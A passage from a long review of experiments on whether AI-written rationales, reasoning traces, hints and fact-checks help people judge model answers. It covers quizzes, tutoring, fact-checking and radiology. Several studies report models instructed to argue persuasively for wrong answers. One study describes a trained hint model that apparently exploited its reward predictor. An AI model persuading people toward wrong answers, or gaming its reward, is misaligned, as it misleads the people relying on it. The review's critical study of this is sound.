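If a model's instructions matter, telling it to argue for a given answer should lower recovery. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions while chatting with a partner, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human partners earned money when they succeeded, and quiz takers earned money for right answers. Each kind of partner was paired with 354 quiz takers.

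Quiz takers chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1% when a human did, a difference of 3.5 points. They accepted a wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a human did, a difference of 10.3 points.

Whether Claude or a human is the better partner for the quiz taker therefore depends on how often the partner argues for the right answer. If half of the arguments are for the right answer, the rates imply an accuracy of 71.5% with Claude and 74.9% with a human. Accuracy is equal when about 75% of the arguments are for the right answer, and above that it is higher with Claude. This break-even point would shift if people got to know their partner better, because Claude became less persuasive over the course of the quiz and the humans did not.

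These results are more reliable than the LSAT results because the groups were much larger and each partner was randomly assigned an answer to defend. But they are further from ordinary decision support, because Claude was instructed to mislead people on half the questions and the human persuaders were online participants with no special knowledge of the subject. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded more people because it wrote with more conviction. An assistant defending its own mistaken answer might write with the same conviction, even without instructions to mislead.

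### Fact-checks that differed in their verdicts

In another large experiment, people did better with human-written texts, but the texts also differed in ways other than who wrote them. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, studied how fact-checks affect belief in political headlines. Participants saw 40 headlines, half of them true, and said whether they believed each one. Some saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's and some saw human-written ones. The outcome was the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed.

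Human-written checks raised this measure by 18.1 points (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 24.0). ChatGPT's checks changed it by −4.5 points (−10.0 to 0.9), so they may have had no effect. The difference is weaker evidence against replacement than it appears, because the human checks always gave the right verdict and ChatGPT's often did not. ChatGPT recognised 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones, calling 4 false and remaining unsure about 13. It ran on GPT-3.5 in early 2023 and often replied that it had no information about the event, a problem that DeVerna and colleagues expect web search to reduce.

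Almost all of the benefit of the human checks came from true headlines, which people believed 15.6 points more often and on which ChatGPT seldom reached a verdict. On false headlines, where both usually gave the right verdict, the human checks hardly changed belief, and ChatGPT's correct verdicts had no significant effect either. So there is little sign that it mattered who wrote the check when the verdicts matched. ChatGPT's checks did harm when they were wrong or inconclusive. People believed true headlines 12.8 points less often when ChatGPT labeled them false, and false headlines 9.1 points more often when its check was inconclusive.

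DeVerna, rather than professional fact-checkers, wrote the human checks to a fixed pattern: a plain verdict, then a comment on the publisher's reputation and a few supporting details. The researchers added the group that saw these checks at the request of reviewers and collected its data in 2024, a year after the rest. Participants knew when a check came from ChatGPT, but those who saw the human checks were not told who had written them. The experiment shows that people were better off with an accurate fact-checker than with the ChatGPT of 2023. To compare the rationales, the researchers would have had to attach both kinds of text to the same verdicts.

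### Hints and worked solutions

Education researchers have compared human and model texts more directly, but they measure what people learn from the texts, not how people judge a recommendation. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports an experiment in which 274 online participants practised algebra or statistics with hints from human tutors, worked solutions from ChatGPT, or neither. All participants took the same three-question test before and after five practice problems.

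Scores rose by 17.0 points with ChatGPT's help, 11.6 with the tutors' help and 1.9 with neither. Only the gain with ChatGPT was significantly larger than the gain without help. The difference between ChatGPT and the tutors was not significant (p = .416), but that alone does not establish the equivalence claimed in the title. The ChatGPT group also started about ten points lower (43.5% against 53.5%), which left it more room to improve, and it still finished with a lower average (60.5% against 65.1%). The initial gap was partly due to more people in the ChatGPT group happening to get college algebra, the hardest subject.

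About a third of ChatGPT's solutions contained wrong steps and a wrong answer. Bhandari checked every solution beforehand and removed any problem whose solution was faulty, so the experiment compares human hints only with ChatGPT's correct solutions. It does not measure how faulty solutions would have affected learners, and this gap matters more to the question of replacement than the results for the correct ones. The check took about 38 seconds per problem, far less than writing a hint, so having a model write the hints and a person check them could save most of the work. Having the model solve each problem ten times and keeping the most common answer cut the error rate to 2% or less in algebra and 13% in statistics without human help, but learners did not try solutions selected this way.

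*Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026), a review, describes an experiment on the homework platform ASSISTments in which GPT-3's explanations worked as well as teachers' and better than no support. The review attributes such successes to careful engineering by the tutoring systems' designers.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in the UK that compared fixed hints, chats with human tutors, and chats in which human tutors supervised messages drafted by Google's LearnLM model. Pupils did 10.1 points better on later problems after the supervised chats than after fixed hints (95% credible interval 4.6 to 15.4). They also did 5.5 points better than after chats with human tutors alone, but that interval includes zero (−1.4 to 12.4). Tutors approved 76.4% of the model's drafts with little or no editing. Pupils never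 saw the other drafts in their original form, and those may have been the harmful ones. The advantage over fixed hints may come from the conversation itself, since a fixed hint cannot respond to a pupil's mistake.

### Comparisons that rest on ratings

Many more studies measure which text people prefer, and people fairly often prefer the model's. Like trust ratings, these preferences don't show how well people decide. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) cites a small study by Wan and Chen in which students liked GPT's feedback on physics problems as much as human feedback.

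Experts have been more divided. In *LLM Augmented Intervenable Multimodal Adaptor for Post-operative Complication Prediction* (2026), a panel of thoracic surgeons compared explanations of patients' surgical risks written by surgeons with ones written by language models. The panel judged many of the models' explanations at least as clear as the surgeons', but preferred the surgeons' in other cases. A model's explanation counted as worse if it omitted a critical risk factor, drew an implausible conclusion, exaggerated the risk or was too long. A reader without the panel's training might notice the length but miss the omitted risk factor. To address such errors, the system lets surgeons correct the model's explanation and then updates the predicted risk.

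The largest comparison comes from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users attach short notes with sources to misleading posts. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran a language model that searched for evidence and posted 1,614 notes over three months, each labeled as AI-written. They compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings by ordinary Community Notes users. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically moderate raters scored the model's notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, which averaged just under 0.8. The advantage was nearly as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters more often credited the model's notes with neutral language and good sources.

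Although the model's notes were rated better, X showed 13.1% of them to the public, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. The model could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which makes a note less likely to be displayed under X's rules. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18).

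According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), human contributors' ratings still determine which notes appear on Community Notes, whether a person or a model wrote them. A model's note can therefore replace a human's if people who usually disagree with one another approve it. Li and Bakker did not test whether readers of the model's notes formed more accurate beliefs about the posts. A note that raters find neutral and well sourced can still be wrong, and readers would have to follow its links to find out.

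## Experiments that show lay readers what the model wrote

People had edited or filtered many of the model-written texts described so far before anyone read them. For example, researchers removed faulty solutions and tutors revised drafts. Several experiments have instead given lay readers the model's unedited text. These experiments can test whether readers use a model's rationale to tell right answers from wrong ones or are merely persuaded by it. They can't show whether an expert would write something better, because they mostly compare the model's text with other things a product could show, such as a bare answer or the source document.

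### Reasoning traces, summaries and justifications

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether seeing this trace helps people judge the answer. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve, but participants had learned enough at school to follow a rationale. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgement.

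The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it by GPT-4o-mini, a post-hoc rationale, or arguments both for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the post-hoc rationales and the two-sided arguments. For the rationales, it was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

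| Shown with the answer | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Post-hoc rationale | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

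False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Because half of the answers were right, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted equals 100% plus the share of right answers they accepted, minus twice their accuracy. Another table in the paper gives slightly different acceptance rates for right answers, but the difference matters little. With that table's rates, readers accepted about 53% of wrong answers when they saw the bare answer, 55% with the trace, 52% with the summary, 58% with the post-hoc rationale and 47% with the two-sided arguments.

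In the table, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted 15 points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. Their d′, calculated from these rates, was 0.57, compared with 0.16 for people who saw only the answer and 0.54 for those who saw arguments on both sides. These results don't support the abstract's claims that reasoning traces and post-hoc rationales are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The description fits post-hoc rationales better than traces, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, but they also raised acceptance of right answers by 14.

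Palod and colleagues also claim in the introduction that traces and post-hoc rationales "significantly increased" false trust, but in the table false trust is highest for the bare answer. They attribute this to readers knowing too little to judge an answer on its own, but that would mean the rationales did help those readers.

The paper reports no significance tests, and each group made only about 200 decisions. Even if these were all independent, the margin of error on a difference in accuracy would be about 10 points, and the largest difference from the bare answer was 6.6 points. Acceptance of right answers rose by slightly more than its margin of about 13 points with the trace and with the post-hoc rationale, but no other difference exceeded its margin. The study is therefore equally weak evidence that traces help and that two-sided arguments reduce overreliance.

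If traces do help, it may be because readers take a muddled trace as a sign that the answer is wrong. Participants called 43.5% of the traces unhelpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer. They accepted 35.6% of the answers that came with those traces and judged 66.7% of them correctly. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. These percentages imply that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

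Many products show only a summary, which can leave such signs out. In the paper's calculus example, the trace contains "But wait", followed by a check of whether a rule applies, but the summary just states the rule.

### Predictions that readers cannot check

A model's prediction about how someone's life will turn out can be wrong even when every fact in its rationale is true. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) studied such predictions by showing 320 participants a table of facts about a real person and a prediction by GPT-4o. Half the participants decided whether a student had passed a course, given details such as study time and absences. The other half decided whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. The model was right about roughly two thirds of the students and three quarters of the adults.

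A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also saw a rationale, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, more persuasive rationales did not make people follow the AI more often or decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly with the style of the rationale or its absence (p = .44). Reliance did differ (p = .03), but the neutral rationales raised it most clearly, while the extremely persuasive ones seemed to put some readers off. The extremely persuasive rationales also slowed people down, even though timing began only once the whole text had appeared.

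In an unplanned analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, which is the pattern persuasion would produce. This also explains why accuracy didn't improve, even though following a model that is usually right should have raised it. About 30% of people were more accurate than the model when they saw only the prediction or a neutral rationale, compared with 23% when the rationale was persuasive, but this difference could be due to chance.

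### A rationale or the source itself

When an answer comes from a document, a product can show the relevant passage instead of a rationale. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared the two. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, extract details from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. Then 162 people judged whether each of 15 details was right. About 30% of the details were wrong. A third of the people could read the whole article, a third saw the three paragraphs that a standard search method ranked most relevant, and a third saw a rationale written by the same model.

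Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .08), but acceptance did. People shown a rationale accepted 86.5% of the details, compared with 64.7% for those shown passages and 71.5% for those shown the article. From these figures and the accuracy rates, we can calculate how often each group accepted right and wrong details.

| Shown with the detail | Right details accepted (calculated) | Wrong details accepted (calculated) | Accuracy | Time per correct judgement |
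|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's rationale | 98% | 60% | 80.8% | 25 seconds |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 83.1% | 33 seconds |
| Whole article | 91% | 26% | 85.7% | 46 seconds |

People with a rationale missed about three times as many errors as people with passages, but they hardly ever rejected a correct detail. Because most details were correct, the two effects almost cancelled out in the accuracy scores. If people behaved the same way at every error rate, rationales would give higher accuracy than passages when the model was right more than about 74% of the time, and higher accuracy than the whole article when it was right more than about 82% of the time. That higher accuracy would be of little help to a lawyer or medical researcher whose job is to catch the remaining errors.

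The same rates give a d′ between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups. The rationale seems to have changed how willing people were to accept a detail more than how well they could tell correct details from incorrect ones. These estimates are rough because d′ is very sensitive to small changes in a rate as high as 98%.

Part of the difference may come from how the researchers introduced the rationales. They told participants that "a different AI" would check each detail and explain whether it was correct, but they had actually asked the model to justify the detail. Some of the resulting texts explained that a wrong detail was wrong, and the researchers kept them, but the rest were one-sided defences presented as independent checks. An accurate label might have made readers more careful. The readers of the rationales also couldn't open the article, whereas many users of a real product could.

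Rationales had the strongest effect for details that combined information from several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to a species. The groups were about equally accurate on simple facts, such as a location. People who saw three passages rejected some correct details, perhaps because the passages did not contain everything needed to confirm a list.

A rationale and its source can also appear together, as in *Show me the evidence*, the fact-checking experiment mentioned earlier. Its 208 participants saw an AI's verdict on a claim and could open two source documents with a click. Some also saw a rationale for the verdict, some a rationale for the AI's certainty, and some neither. Participants in all three groups named the documents as the most useful information, but those who had a rationale used them less, turning to them when the rationale seemed insufficient or flawed.

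The design may have understated people's interest in the sources. In pilot sessions, participants read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI's verdict and rationale. The researchers then added a five-minute limit and asked whether people would use the AI's verdict or do more research, rather than whether the claim was true. They also made small edits to the rationales, so the rationales count as curated.

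The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Jingyi Sun, 2026) includes this experiment and distinguishes three qualities of a rationale: faithfulness, plausibility (whether people find it coherent) and utility (whether it helps them achieve their aim). The rationales about certainty came from a method that Sun helped develop. It finds the passages where the sources agree or conflict with each other or with the claim, then has the model describe how these agreements and conflicts affect its certainty. The method was designed for faithfulness, but it could also help with verification, because it directs readers to the conflicting passages.

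### Longer and more confident texts

Readers without access to a source have to judge an answer by the wording of its rationale. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can do this by showing 301 Americans questions with rationales from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and asking how likely the model's answer was to be right. Some questions were trivia, and others were multiple-choice exam questions, most of which participants couldn't have answered themselves.

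People who read the models' default rationales overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the probability the model assigned to its answer. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write short, medium and long rationales that opened by expressing low, medium or high confidence. Longer rationales made people more confident in the answer even when it was no more likely to be right.

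The size of the overestimate depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that evenly covered the range of model confidence, although the models are seldom very unsure about exam questions. On the exam questions they chose, GPT-3.5 was 55% accurate and PaLM 2 was 50% accurate, so even someone who knew roughly how well the models usually performed would have overestimated them. The evidence for the effect of length is stronger because the researchers varied length deliberately.

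The second experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to match a rationale's wording to the model's confidence. When the researchers looked only at rationales that did this, people's estimates were closer to the truth and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. But the remedy is limited by how accurate the model's confidence is. As noted earlier, Cohen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so wording that matched those probabilities would have misled readers.

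### Arguments on both sides

Arguments against an answer could help readers even when the model is confident. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, though the difference from people who saw only the answer was well within the margin of error. The paper's calculus example suggests how this might work. The answer is right, and the case against it lists only mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A reader could notice that the solution contains none of them.

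Two-sided arguments may do harm when people already have good judgement. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2026) used 100 common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o generated arguments for and against the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. People rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both, giving 3,000 ratings. The researchers compared these with ratings from other people who had read no arguments.

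When lay readers were shown an argument for an answer, they found wrong answers more plausible, by almost half a point, but right answers less plausible, by 0.26 points on questions about social situations and 0.44 on general questions. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for an obvious answer leads people to question whether it is obvious.

When readers saw arguments for and against an answer, right answers lost about 0.7 points while wrong ones barely changed. The gap between them therefore shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0 on the social questions and from 1.9 to 1.5 on the general ones. On the radio question, GPT-4o argued against the right answer, "bedroom", on the grounds that many people share their homes. This kind of objection is true but trivial, yet it still seems to sway readers when it is as long as the argument for the answer.

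Participants in the calculus experiment who said they knew the answer immediately show a similar pattern. They judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly without a rationale and 61.5% with arguments on both sides. People who thought they might solve the problem given more time did better with the arguments, judging 64.0% correctly, compared with 47.4% without a rationale. The contrast is only suggestive because few people claimed to know an answer, but it would be consistent with two-sided arguments helping people who were unsure and unsettling those who had good reason to be confident.

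### Training a model on readers' decisions

All of these rationales came from models that nobody had trained to improve readers' decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced earlier, describes an attempt to do this for the task of telling whether a person or an AI wrote a passage. The rationales were short hints that began "Look for" and gave no verdict. The training had three steps:

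1. Three leading models wrote hints for 2,712 passages, and volunteers made 21,263 decisions with their help.
2. The researchers used these decisions to train a predictor of how a reader would decide, given a passage and a hint.
3. They trained another model, Qwen 3.6, to write new hints, rewarding it according to the predicted probability that a reader would answer correctly.

In the test, 1,277 people judged new passages. The researchers compared the trained model with several alternatives, including two other versions of the same model, one trained on which hints people preferred and one trained to classify the passages correctly itself.

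| Source of the hints | Accuracy on human-written passages | Accuracy on AI-written passages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 55.0% | 45.4% | 50.2% |
| Untrained model | 59.9% | 42.4% | 51.2% |
| Untrained model given examples of good and bad hints | 63.3% | 42.6% | 53.1% |
| Trained on readers' preferences | 62.9% | 44.9% | 54.0% |
| Trained on its own accuracy | 61.1% | 48.2% | 54.7% |
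| Trained on a language model's decisions | 61.9% | 48.3% | 55.2% |
| Trained on people's decisions | 66.7% | 60.8% | 63.8% |

On human-written passages, readers were right 66.7% of the time with the trained model's hints and 59.9% to 63.3% of the time with the others. This lead was small, and over the two strongest alternatives it could be due to chance. Most of the gain came from AI-written passages, where readers were right 60.8% of the time with the trained model's hints and at most 48.3% of the time with any others.

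The other hints mainly helped people recognise human writing. They tended to draw attention to slang, emotion or small mistakes, even in AI-written text. For AI-written passages, a language model classified fewer than 40% of these hints as pointing towards AI authorship, compared with 81.4% of the trained model's hints. In the data collected for training, readers of AI-written passages were right 65.3% of the time when the hint pointed to an AI and 37.3% when it pointed to a human.

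The hints thus work much like an indirect way of giving readers the model's verdict, and the study had no group that saw the verdict itself. The model trained on its own accuracy could classify 85.6% of passages correctly. Readers who accepted its verdicts would have done as well, while those given the best hints reached only 63.8%. The training made the hints more useful than other hints, but the experiment can't show that they were more useful than the model's answer. When a model is wrong about a passage, its hints may also mislead readers.

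The hints helped real people less than predicted. Readers' accuracy with the trained model's hints was 63.7% before statistical adjustment, compared with the predictor's estimate of 71.2%. The model may have learned to write hints that worked better on the predictor than on people. The groups also varied in size from 38 to 350 people, and the researchers did not run them all at the same time, so differences between visitors may have affected the comparison. But the method also worked on a second task, guessing a US politician's party from a speech. Readers were right 61.7% of the time with the trained model's hints, 51.2% with hints from an untrained model given examples, and 50.7% with no hints.

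Training on preferences raised accuracy much less, although readers preferred the resulting hints to the original ones in 62.2% of comparisons. When two hints differed by more than 50 words, readers chose the longer one 58.7% of the time, so a model trained on their preferences may learn to write more without becoming more useful. A company that chooses rationales by asking users which they prefer could likewise end up with longer rationales that are no more useful.

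### Language models as stand-in readers

Recruiting thousands of readers is expensive, and using a language model in their place is cheaper. The hint study tested this by giving Qwen 3.6 the same passages and hints as the volunteers. The model classified 76.4% of the passages correctly, compared with 51.3% for the volunteers, probably because it could already recognise AI-written text without the hints. A developer who relied on this test would have concluded that the hints worked well, when they were almost useless to people.

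People were right 55.2% of the time with hints trained on the stand-in's decisions, 8.6 points less than with hints trained on people's decisions. The predictor trained on people was more accurate than the stand-in. Its estimates of how often people would answer "human" were off by 4.5 points on average across the four trained models.

When language models stand in for human readers, their ratings can also move in the opposite direction from people's. Palta and colleagues gave their arguments to 17 models as well. Arguments for a right answer lowered its rating among people but raised it among the models, by about 0.25 points for OpenAI's models and 0.3 to 0.4 for the others. The models resembled people in other respects, and arguments against an answer lowered both groups' ratings. But someone who used the models to test whether a rationale helps readers recognise a right answer would have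 wrongly concluded that it does.

### Chosen cases and a single reply

In these experiments, the researchers mostly left the rationales as the models wrote them but chose which answers the rationales accompanied. Irons and colleagues had to create errors because all 15 of the model's original details were accurate. Marusich and colleagues used only cases where GPT-4o made the same prediction whichever style of rationale they requested, which may have removed some of the cases where its predictions were least certain. The experiments can therefore show how people respond to a model's text, but not how often users would see a bad rationale for a wrong answer.

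Which design leads to higher accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Palod and colleagues used an AI that was right half the time, and accuracy was 60.4% with both the reasoning trace and the two-sided arguments. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, accuracy would have been about 74% with the trace and 67% with the arguments. If the AI had usually been wrong, accuracy would have been higher with the arguments.

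Readers in these experiments also saw one fixed text per answer and couldn't ask about a step they doubted. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a design in which participants who think an answer is wrong give one round of feedback on the step where they see the error, and the model answers again. The researchers then count how many wrong answers this corrects. That count depends on how the model responds to feedback as well as on the reader's ability to find the mistake.

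## Clinical experiments that score the answer and the rationale separately

Doctors have the training to check a doubtful step in a rationale, which lay readers often cannot do, and researchers can ask specialists to score a model's text. Several clinical experiments score the answer and the rationale separately, unlike the physician trials with planted errors. They can therefore show how often each combination of answer quality and rationale quality occurs and how doctors respond to it.

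### Four combinations on chest X-rays

For *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 medical students and doctors, most of them in the UK or Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant reviewed 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The suggestion appeared alone for 20 X-rays, with a heatmap of the relevant area for 20, with a text rationale for 20, and with both for 20. The AI's suggestions were correct for 70% of the X-rays.

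Kayser and colleagues built the model for this purpose and trained it on reasons that radiologists had given in routine reports. It predicted a finding and then wrote a matching rationale. Three experienced radiologists judged whether each suggestion was right and scored each rationale from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained. The researchers split the rationale scores at the median and combined them with whether the suggestion was right. This gave four combinations, which they named and illustrated as follows.

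| | Rationale scored low | Rationale scored high |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Confusing: the AI correctly identifies aspiration (inhaled food or fluid), but the poor rationales make readers less accurate than the suggestion alone | Convincing: the AI correctly identifies pneumonia, and most readers agree |
| **AI wrong** | Revealing: the AI wrongly suggests a partly collapsed lung, and the poor rationales help readers notice the mistake | Misleading: the AI wrongly suggests bleeding in the lung, and the good rationales lead readers to agree |

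The confusing and misleading cells correspond to what Fok and Weld call "right for the wrong reason" and "plausible but wrong".

Text rationales did the most harm when they were fairly correct but accompanied wrong advice. Participants were then 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the advice than when they saw no rationale. Across all the wrong suggestions, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heatmaps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with text and heatmaps together.

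By contrast, text did better than the alternatives when the advice was right but the rationale was poor (the confusing cell). Participants there were 6.6 points more accurate with a text rationale than with a heatmap. The paper's general claim that a poor rationale for a right answer lowers accuracy therefore rests mainly on the heatmap results. Participants tended to accept text whatever its quality. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when its advice came with text alone and 63.8% on average in the other conditions, which suggests that the text persuaded them more than it helped them check the advice.

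Participants nevertheless ranked the text-only system first on average and the heatmap-only system last, behind the system with no rationale. They also thought the heatmap system was 17% less accurate than the text system, although both made the same predictions. Text combined with a heatmap worked best when the rationale matched the advice in quality, in the convincing and revealing cells. In those cells it raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no rationale, while text alone gave no gain. This benefit remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but some of the other results did not.

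The 10.1-point figure comes from few X-rays. About 24 of the 80 suggestions were wrong, and fewer than half of those can have had rationales that scored above the median, since rationales for wrong suggestions usually scored lower. The comparison also used slightly different X-rays on each side, because the condition without rationales had no scores and the researchers sorted its X-rays by the average score of the three kinds of explanation. Their statistical model allowed for some X-rays being harder than others, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

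The score also meant something different for right and wrong advice. If the advice was right, the radiologists scored how correctly the text explained the finding, and if it was wrong, they scored how correctly the text described signs that would be relevant to the suggested finding. When the advice wrongly suggested pneumonia, a high score meant that the text pointed to real signs of the kind pneumonia produces. An X-ray with such signs is probably easier to misread as pneumonia. The researchers did not assign good and bad rationales at random, so some of the apparent effect of a good rationale may come from a misleading image.

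### Radiologists and unedited GPT-4

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose language model with more experienced readers. The 101 American radiologists who took part had an average of 13.6 years in medicine. Each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, giving 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two scans. The radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list, and only fully correct answers counted.

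One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

- a standard reply, with one diagnosis and little or no reasoning (about 63 words)
- a list of the five likeliest diagnoses with a short justification for each (about 209 words)
- a step-by-step rationale leading to one diagnosis (about 189 words)

The researchers kept all of GPT-4's errors. Radiologists who saw step-by-step rationales were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard reply (0.3 to 14.2), and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list (3.2 to 16.3). Neither the standard reply nor the list significantly improved accuracy over working without AI.

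The researchers also scored each rationale as correct or incorrect and counted how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's. For the list, the table shows how often the radiologists matched its first diagnosis.

| GPT-4's output | Standard reply | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct rationale | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect rationale | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
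| Wrong diagnosis, correct rationale | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect rationale | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step rationales gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 over 90% of the time when GPT-4 was right and 30.4% when it was wrong. Errors in the rationale made no visible difference when the diagnosis was right. The radiologists may have judged the diagnosis from the scans and paid little attention to the steps, or the errors may have been too minor to matter. Many radiologists would also have reached the right diagnosis without GPT-4.

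GPT-4's list of five diagnoses led radiologists to repeat far more of its wrong diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so readers stop thinking of others. In the LSAT experiment, by contrast, recovery was highest when GPT-5 commented on all four options. But the LSAT students already had the four options in front of them, while GPT-4's list could omit the right diagnosis.

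### Whether the steps helped radiologists catch errors

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's mistakes. Their figures support an advantage over the list but not over the standard reply, because radiologists repeated roughly the same share of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning as with the standard reply.

The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote step by step and in 75% when it gave the standard reply. With 23 radiologists in the step-by-step group, the published percentages fit only one division of its 20 cases: eight right diagnoses with a correct rationale, eight right diagnoses with an incorrect rationale, and four wrong diagnoses. Radiologists in this group therefore accepted 92.4% of GPT-4's right diagnoses, which contributed 0.80 × 92.4 = 73.9 points to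 the group's accuracy. For the standard reply, the same calculation gives an acceptance rate of 88.9% and a contribution of 0.75 × 88.9 = 66.7 points. The difference of 7.2 points equals the whole gap in accuracy between the groups, so corrected mistakes must have contributed about the same in both.

When GPT-4 was wrong, the radiologists in the step-by-step group avoided its diagnosis 70% of the time but found the right one at most about 30% of the time. The 30% limit follows from the paper's statement that GPT-4 alone, which was right in 80% of cases, was more accurate than every group of radiologists. The step-by-step group must therefore have scored below 80%, with at most about six percentage points coming from the fifth of cases where GPT-4 was wrong.

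The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from GPT-4's accuracy in two ways. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the rationale were correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the other two groups with AI. They also compared only the cases in which the diagnosis and rationale were both correct in every format or both incorrect in every format. The step-by-step format had no significant advantage on those cases, where the radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step rationales, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the standard reply and 77.6% without AI.

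The matched comparison is fairer but inconclusive. Its percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, most of them apparently easy, and scores near 95% leave little room for one format to do better than another. As Spitzer and colleagues point out, matching also removes the cases in which the format may have made the most difference. The statistical adjustment keeps all 20 cases, but it compares formats partly across different cases. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that radiologists did better with GPT-4's step-by-step output than without AI, but much weaker evidence that the steps themselves caused the improvement.

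The cells are also small. The 30.4% figure for wrong diagnoses comes from 92 decisions on only four cases, so one unusually tempting mistake could change it considerably. GPT-4 was also an old model when the radiologists took part in late 2025. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they do make may be harder to spot.

### Good reasons for wrong answers

Two later studies also found that better support for an answer has opposite effects depending on whether the answer is right. Jiyoung Song and colleagues had ten readers assess 100 chest-imaging cases with suggestions and rationales from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, higher-quality rationales were associated with lower odds of rejecting a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and higher odds of accepting an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71).

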